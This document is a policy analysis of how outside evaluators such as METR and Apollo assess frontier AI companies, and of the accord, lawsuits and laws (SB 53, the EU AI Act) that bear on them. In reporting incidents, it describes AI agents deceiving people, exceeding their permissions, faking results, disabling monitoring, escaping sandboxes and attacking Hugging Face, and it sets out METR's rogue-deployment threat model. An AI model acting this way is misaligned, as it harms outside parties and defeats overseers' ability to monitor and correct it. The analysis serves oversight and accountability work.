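An assessment depends first on access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator sends a model prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer would. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), a paper on testing general-purpose AI, compares this to doing biology without a microscope. Deeper access can include the model's raw written reasoning, copies of the model saved partway through training, the training data and code, and logs of what the model did inside the company. Prompts can show what a model can do, and training records may show why it behaves as it does. To learn whether the company responded to an alarm, an evaluator needs internal logs and conversations with staff.

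Evaluators also need enough expertise to notice missing information and enough time to ask about it. They need independence, so that they don't lose income, access or their next job over an unwelcome result. They must be free to publish, or at least to tell readers what the company removed. And someone with power over the model must be required to respond, or the company can ignore a critical report.

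Early evaluations lacked most of this. In 2023 METR, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR later asked readers not to call this work an audit. The team had signed nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. No one formally expected its findings to influence a release.

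Since then, evaluators' access has improved faster than their freedom to publish. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version (roughly, one without its guardrails). But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. They may not have changed anything, but because the company could have blocked criticism, readers can't give METR's favorable statements full weight.

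OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists several purposes for outside assessments, including validating the company's safety claims and protecting against blind spots. Evaluators can check a claim using evidence the company selects, provided it selects fairly, but to find blind spots they have to be able to choose what to examine.

### METR's report on four companies

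METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR assessed companies rather than particular models so that it could repeat the assessment at regular intervals instead of waiting for releases. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

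METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged what AI agents were capable of using benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or stealth.

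The evidence on motive included public reports, incidents that companies had disclosed privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards.

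METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Seven weeks after METR published this, OpenAI began the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so the attack wasn't strictly a rogue deployment, but nobody had authorized what the agents did. METR had warned the companies and the public about the general danger, but it had no way to make OpenAI change its tests.

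METR disclosed the terms it had accepted. A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another one started and left. Companies could also remove or anonymize non-public details, and METR noted a removal only when it considered the missing detail highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

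METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

Pressure from the companies would tend to make a report more reassuring, so it probably doesn't explain the finding that agents could start rogue deployments. The finding that companies could still shut them down deserves more caution, although METR stands by it. Readers also can't tell from the report which company had the weakest safeguards, which may be what a customer or regulator most wants to know.

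### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine a single incident in detail but gave them little time. It first invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood for two days. According to METR, OpenAI then asked them back twice, for a total of six days on site between July 29 and August 16.

On the second visit, the investigators asked how OpenAI had put together the records it had given them. On the third, they received a more complete set of transcripts and discovered that they had misunderstood an important name, "PHASEONE," which the agents kept mentioning. They had taken it to be a phase of a joint project, but it usually referred to an agent that was organizing much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days, they could easily have published the mistake.

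OpenAI defined the questions and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to quote only thirty excerpts of the models' raw reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase some others. But OpenAI also gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR thought the company had been very forthcoming.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident. It says this influenced how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stands by its main claims. The concern is reasonable, since a company that regrets letting investigators in can refuse next time. It applies to every voluntary investigation, and only requiring companies to admit investigators would remove it.

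Another evaluation at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms. Between July 21 and August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that monitors the company's agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

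Some secrecy was sensible, because publishing all of a monitoring system's flaws would help an attacker or a misbehaving agent get around it. But the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, even though saying that a redaction exists need not reveal any flaw. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The researchers had not verified the fixes, so the public has only the company's word that it acted on the findings.

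Evaluators can be blunt when the terms allow it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research and development in Anthropic's February risk report, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Because Anthropic had put its reasoning in writing, METR could criticize that reasoning without having to show that the conclusion was false.

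### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open during negotiations. The fear has some basis, since METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

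Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 and OpenAI on November 16. The table draws on Reuters for Anthropic's program, and on NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* and Zvi Mowshowitz for OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff with the fullest access; SecureBio and others with less | Apollo Research (a team of six), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
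| Scope | METR: the company's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed task for each organization |
| Duration | METR: no end date reported | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo: approved staff, with others on request. No Slack access for any evaluator |
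| Publication | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | METR: narrow, defined categories, which it can dispute in public | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR is in it so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging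 Face. Readers need to know an evaluator's tier before relying on its report, because organizations called "independent evaluators" can have very different degrees of freedom.

Anthropic has largely kept Amodei's promise in METR's case. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic wants its employees to treat METR's team like colleagues working on alignment risks. METR's finding about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own work resulted from this arrangement, and Anthropic might have preferred to present that finding in its own way.

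METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on architecture may become serious. If a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's Astra, an evaluator would want to know whether the next model's reasoning will be even less visible. Without details of the design, METR may be able to measure the change but not explain it.

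#### OpenAI's four assignments

OpenAI has divided the work by subject. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. It will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that even demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

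These jobs are useful and involve real access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible for the work.

Even so, the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem really able to talk to employees. Without access to Slack, none of the four can see what employees tell one another. Mowshowitz adds that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

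The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October have also criticized the program. Mikita Balesni recalls that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that sounded far short of what Altman had already publicly promised. Tomek Korbak calls the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly. Both have a grievance against the company, but the announced terms support their factual claims.

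OpenAI replied that no standard exists yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practices. The lack of a standard explains why each of the four organizations has different terms, but not why those terms differ from the promise, since Altman could know what an OpenAI employee can see without an industry standard. Anthropic had also announced a fuller arrangement a month earlier.

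OpenAI said the program supports its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls. The program may well do that, but the accord doesn't provide for the employee-like access Altman promised, so OpenAI could satisfy the accord and still fall short of his promise.

#### Talking to staff

Apollo's rules on conversations with employees can weaken an assessment. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Some employees reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face attack. If one of them had gone to Apollo instead, without already being approved, OpenAI would probably have learned about the conversation before it began.

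Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a rumor in an official-looking report could do unfair damage. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but the public would not learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

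One advantage of the narrow assignment is that the team has a good chance of testing all four claims in four months. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it couldn't assess. The program is a reasonable start for checking OpenAI's claims, but it is much weaker at finding blind spots, because OpenAI helped choose where the assessors would look. The blind spot in July was a category of test that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover, and an assessor studying something else might never have noticed it.

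### The comparison with bank examiners and auditors

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," while regulators of large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread.

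Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each METR evaluator. Many of those employees do work that METR has no reason to examine, so the ratio makes the task look harder than it is. But it also leaves out the company's AI agents, which can produce far more material than its employees. METR's own agents did much of the reading after the Hugging Face attack, but they were too unreliable to make up for the small number of evaluators. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which seems a sensible test.

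METR depends less than financial auditors do on payment from the companies it assesses. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no compensation for risk assessments, although companies give it free access to models and computing credits. It used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in the Hugging Face investigation. It also has its own funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to mid-August. Financial auditors collect their fees from the companies whose accounts they check. Some bank regulators also live on fees from the banks they supervise, but a bank can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the findings.

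METR's weakness is that it depends on companies for access it can't get elsewhere. It has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement, because they publish their models' weights, but it can't do that with an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies also choose their evaluators, whereas banks can't choose their examiners. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of an assessment team.

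Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is unusual for an independent evaluator to assess a company that might buy it.

Social ties are harder to measure. AI safety is a small field, and its researchers move between companies and evaluators. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This connection doesn't show that METR favors OpenAI. METR's remarks about protecting its relationships are better evidence that such ties matter, and Karpf's point about Anthropic's salaries suggests that they could grow stronger.

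American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have been examining. AI companies and evaluators could agree to a similar rule without waiting for a statute. Evaluators would then lose some valuable job offers, so METR might have to pay more to keep its staff. OpenAI's short assignments reduce the risk that evaluators will grow too close to the company, but also leave them less time to learn how it works.

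The comparison is weakest on legal powers. Bank supervisors can demand records and force a bank to fix problems. Auditors can't give such orders, but a company listed in the United States needs an auditor's opinion on its annual accounts and must tell the public promptly if it dismisses the auditor. METR has nothing comparable, and it said its four-company pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability." Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, but the reported terms don't resolve SE Gyges's objection that the company can end the arrangement when it likes.

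Anthropic has advertised METR's access widely, so throwing METR out after a critical report would damage Anthropic's reputation among recruits and regulators. This gives METR some protection, but only if the public finds out. Companies could therefore copy the rule for auditors by promising to announce any evaluator's departure within days and to let the evaluator publish its own account of what happened. Such a promise would rule out the silent exit that METR offered in its pilot.

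### What METR asked for in October

In October 2026, METR proposed a more thorough alignment assessment to establish the worst outcomes that a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. Evaluators would survey misalignment broadly instead of examining a single run. Ideally, they would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

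Access to the training code matters because it lets evaluators run experiments. Training records can show that a model started to cheat. With the code, an evaluator could change one reward, retrain a smaller model and see whether the cheating goes away. That would be much stronger evidence about the cause than an engineer's recollection or a theory based on old logs.

METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. After serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major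 developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assignment is narrower than what METR proposed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and sample saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. That could reveal a great deal about how misbehavior develops, but the chosen run is the largest and may not be typical of the others. METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about its scope.

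The main argument against METR's full proposal is that each additional person with access to the code adds a risk of leaks. Companies can reduce that risk without controlling the evaluators' findings. OpenAI kept the researchers' devices on its premises in the summer, and a waiting period before evaluators join a competitor would also help.

Better access wouldn't oblige a company to respond. Evaluators could send their unredacted report to the directors responsible for safety, who would have to answer it in writing by a fixed date. At OpenAI, the report would go to the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's trustees should get the report too, since none of them is an alignment specialist.

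## What turns a promise into a legal duty?

A company has a legal duty to keep a safety promise only if someone outside it can go to court or impose a penalty when it doesn't. Most of the promises frontier AI companies make began without any such means of enforcement, and the White House accord of September 2026 still has none. Consumer protection law can apply to a promise that misleads people, and laws in California and the European Union now require some safety work. By early December 2026, California had sued OpenAI, and regulators in Washington and Brussels were examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. But no frontier AI company was publicly known to have paid a fine over how it trains or tests its models.

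### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on September 29. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
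2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The first layer addresses the failure behind the Hugging Face attack. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) requires companies to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." Many safety frameworks contain less than this about training.

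The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding." The National Law Review lists the provisions a regulator would need that the accord lacks. The accord sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It doesn't define an independent auditor, specify what the auditor must test or require anyone to publish the results. A board committee that receives a damning report must ensure that the company fixes the problems, but the accord doesn't specify how, or whether training must stop in the meantime.

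CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates that the White House announced on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

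Dates make the accord much easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so at first it may have nothing agreed to audit against. The standards are also internal, which suggests that each company will write its own. And a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on terms as restrictive as those of some of OpenAI's current evaluations.

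Voluntary pledges to a president may not last beyond his term. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety pledges they had made to the Biden administration. Only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. No one could have made either company answer, though declining to comment doesn't mean they had dropped their pledges.

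### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes enforce a promise that no AI law required a company to make, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. Broadly, these are claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The company doesn't have to intend the deception.

Suppose a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its training controls, but no auditor does. The FTC could bring a case, and the company would probably settle by accepting an order to stop making false claims and perhaps to improve its controls. The order would create a binding duty, and the company could be fined for each violation of it. In a typical case, the company would not be fined for the original false claim.

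The accord itself would be harder to enforce this way. It is easier for the FTC to show that an auditor doesn't exist than to show that a company's controls aren't "robust." A company could also openly withdraw a promise, and customers could then no longer claim that it misled them. Deception law fits poorly when the victim never relied on the promise, as with Hugging Face. In such cases the FTC could use its power over unfair practices, but it would have to show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the harm.

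The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI companies. Two weeks later it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each runs to more than 50 pages and demands records on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency reportedly also wants testimony from senior executives. The request for marketing records makes sense in a deception case, because investigators can compare a company's advertising with its own records.

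The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to penalties or end without action. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in a hacking test do real damage. But he also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as focused more on American leadership in AI than on regulation. The Cato Institute asks whether a favorable audit would protect a company from a lawsuit, which the accord does not settle.

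#### California's case against OpenAI

California has gone further than the FTC. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

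The deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's conduct matched its public statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has since admitted that its monitors didn't cover the tests that led to the attack. The court will have to decide what the company promised and whether a reader would have understood the promise to cover that kind of test.

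According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. Other companies' failures don't make a misleading statement true, but they could help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as anyone else in the industry. No court has ruled on any of this.

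California wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe about $200,000 if the court counted the more than 80 incidents OpenAI reported to the state in which it lost control of agents, or $2.5 billion if it counted every reader of a misleading claim and a million Californians had read it. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum.

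The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI. A company that searches its logs and reports what it finds gives prosecutors more evidence than a company that doesn't look. Courts and regulators can reduce this disincentive by treating prompt reports leniently and punishing concealment severely, but no public account of the suit indicates that OpenAI will get credit for its candor.

### What the new laws require

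California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law. The state can therefore seek a fine from a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, even if nobody was misled.

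The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including reporting incidents, but the section on fines applies only to large developers.

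New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, as well as disclose them. An accompanying voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how to comply, and a company that declines to sign it must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements.

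| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect models from theft; report serious incidents |
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with safety duties for the most capable |
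| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of annual worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more |

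Neither California's law nor New York's requires companies to hire an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 would require annual audits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in court. California's AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. A state that keeps a register can remove auditors from it, which would settle one of the questions the White House accord leaves open.

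Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. They also removed companies' assessments of internal use from public view. Late in the process, they dropped a requirement for outside audits. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* observed at the time that this left enforcement almost entirely dependent on whistleblowers.

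### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December 2026. The two claims in the suit against OpenAI rest on older laws, although a breach of SB 53 might count as an unlawful practice under one of them.

The Hugging Face attack shows why SB 53 can be hard to apply. The law requires a report when a model causes death or injury through a loss of control, when someone tampers with or steals its weights and injury follows, or when a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, causes actual harm. The attack fell far short of all three conditions.

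A fourth category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. It could include an episode Bonta cites, in which OpenAI found that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But the state would also have to show that the deception pointed to a materially greater catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported the episode under SB 53, because such reports are confidential. The state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

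In the best-known alleged breach, the Midas Project claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking. The watchdog group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute shows how much a company gains from interpreting its own rules, at least until a court interprets them.

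#### Questions from Brussels

The EU's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, which is quick for European regulators. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data. The Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers don't settle the matter.

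In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

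The companies have a serious legal defense, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the EU would not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that the act applies if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market.

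On that reading, a careless test would be illegal only if the agents escaped the sandbox. That gives companies a reason to build better sandboxes, but it may do little about badly run tests that happen to cause no trouble. The Hugging Face attack also happened three weeks before the enforcement powers began, which could give OpenAI another argument.

### How large the fines are

The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53, $1 million, is tiny for a frontier AI company. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year, so it took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The EU's 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. California would have to prove about 2,000 separate violations to reach that amount.

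One quarter's revenue isn't an audited annual figure, and the EU would use the previous financial year's sales, which are lower for a fast-growing company. A firmer figure is available for Alphabet, Google's parent, whose audited revenue for 2025 was about $403 billion. At that rate, Alphabet takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum penalty in under 80 seconds, while the EU's maximum would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

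A fine is also a weaker deterrent when complying costs more. OpenAI says that searching its old logs for misbehavior costs more than $500,000 a day, so two days of searching cost as much as the largest SB 53 fine. The earlier estimates of what Anthropic's six-week delay cost ran from $34 million to $6.8 billion. SB 53's maximum fine is well below that range, while the EU's falls within it. A company that weighed only the fine against the cost of complying would rarely delay a model to comply with California's law, but might well do so to comply with the EU's.

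The real gap between the EU's threat and California's is probably smaller than the ratio of 2,000 to one suggests. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, which weakens the EU's threat. A finding that Anthropic had lied about catastrophic risk would also hurt it with recruits, business customers and the investors who bought its shares in November, which strengthens California's.

### Rules a company writes for itself

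Critics object that disclosure laws only make a company follow rules it wrote itself. SB 53 is open to this objection. It lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the risks of internal use, but doesn't set an acceptable level of danger. A company could set a threshold so high that none of its models would ever cross it.

The law may even discourage good rules, because once a precise promise can lead to a fine, a cautious lawyer will recommend a vague one. For example, a prosecutor could much more easily show that OpenAI missed its target of pausing a suspicious activity within an hour of detection than that a company broke a promise to "respond promptly".

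Companies can also change their rules. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and it did not prohibit the change.

Still, such laws do change what companies must do. SB 53 requires a report by the time a new frontier model becomes available to outsiders, even if the company calls the model experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that model was above the computing threshold, Google's three-week delay would now be illegal. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model, a claim that would now have to satisfy the law's definition instead of the company's.

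SB 53 would probably have had less effect on the decision of June 27, when OpenAI's staff found agents using a forbidden message board and let the test continue. The law requires a company's framework to describe how it handles models that get around its oversight, but it doesn't require the company to stop a test when it finds one. Unless OpenAI's own framework required the staff to stop the test, they broke no rule that California could enforce.

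The objection largely holds for how much risk a company may take, but mostly not for what it must reveal. Europe's law partly answers the objection, because the Commission can decide that a company's measures are inadequate even if the company followed its own framework. California could get some of the same benefit by setting a few minimum rules, such as requiring live monitoring of any test in which a frontier model can run code, and leaving the rest to the companies.

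### An industry body to write the rules

An industry body might write the rules if companies shouldn't write their own and legislatures are too slow. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led organization similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. He wanted testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous." Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September, and that it would test advanced models before release.

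FINRA is a private organization funded largely by fees and fines from the firms it regulates. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from the law, which generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body without compulsory membership would lack this power, because a company facing expulsion could simply leave and keep selling its models.

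The proposal's main advantage is speed. Engineers who work with the newest models could replace an outdated hacking test within weeks, while a legislature might need years. Members would also have some reason to be strict with one another, since one company's disaster could lead to regulation of them all.

The danger is regulatory capture, where companies come to control their regulator. Three companies would fund this regulator, supply most of its experts and understand its tests better than anyone else. They might choose tests that their own models already pass, or requirements that a smaller rival can't afford. The Cato Institute makes a similar criticism of the White House accord, whose signers are shaping rules for companies that had no say in them. A body that tests models only before release would also miss the stage when the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

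Elon Musk suggested that rivals, including several Chinese companies, should test each other's models. Competitors are unlikely to be captured by the companies they test, because they have good reason to find faults. But they also have reasons to exaggerate those faults and to use the tests to learn about a rival's model, so someone neutral would have to check the results.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would instead require companies to give outside evaluators access to their development work. If Congress passed it, companies could no longer end the access they now grant voluntarily, whatever happened to the industry body.

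### What liability for harm would add

SB 53 fines a company for breaking its rules, whereas liability makes the company pay the people it hurts, even if no rule covered what it did. Liability also grows with the damage, while the maximum fine under SB 53 is fixed. California considered a form of liability in SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but it was left out of SB 53.

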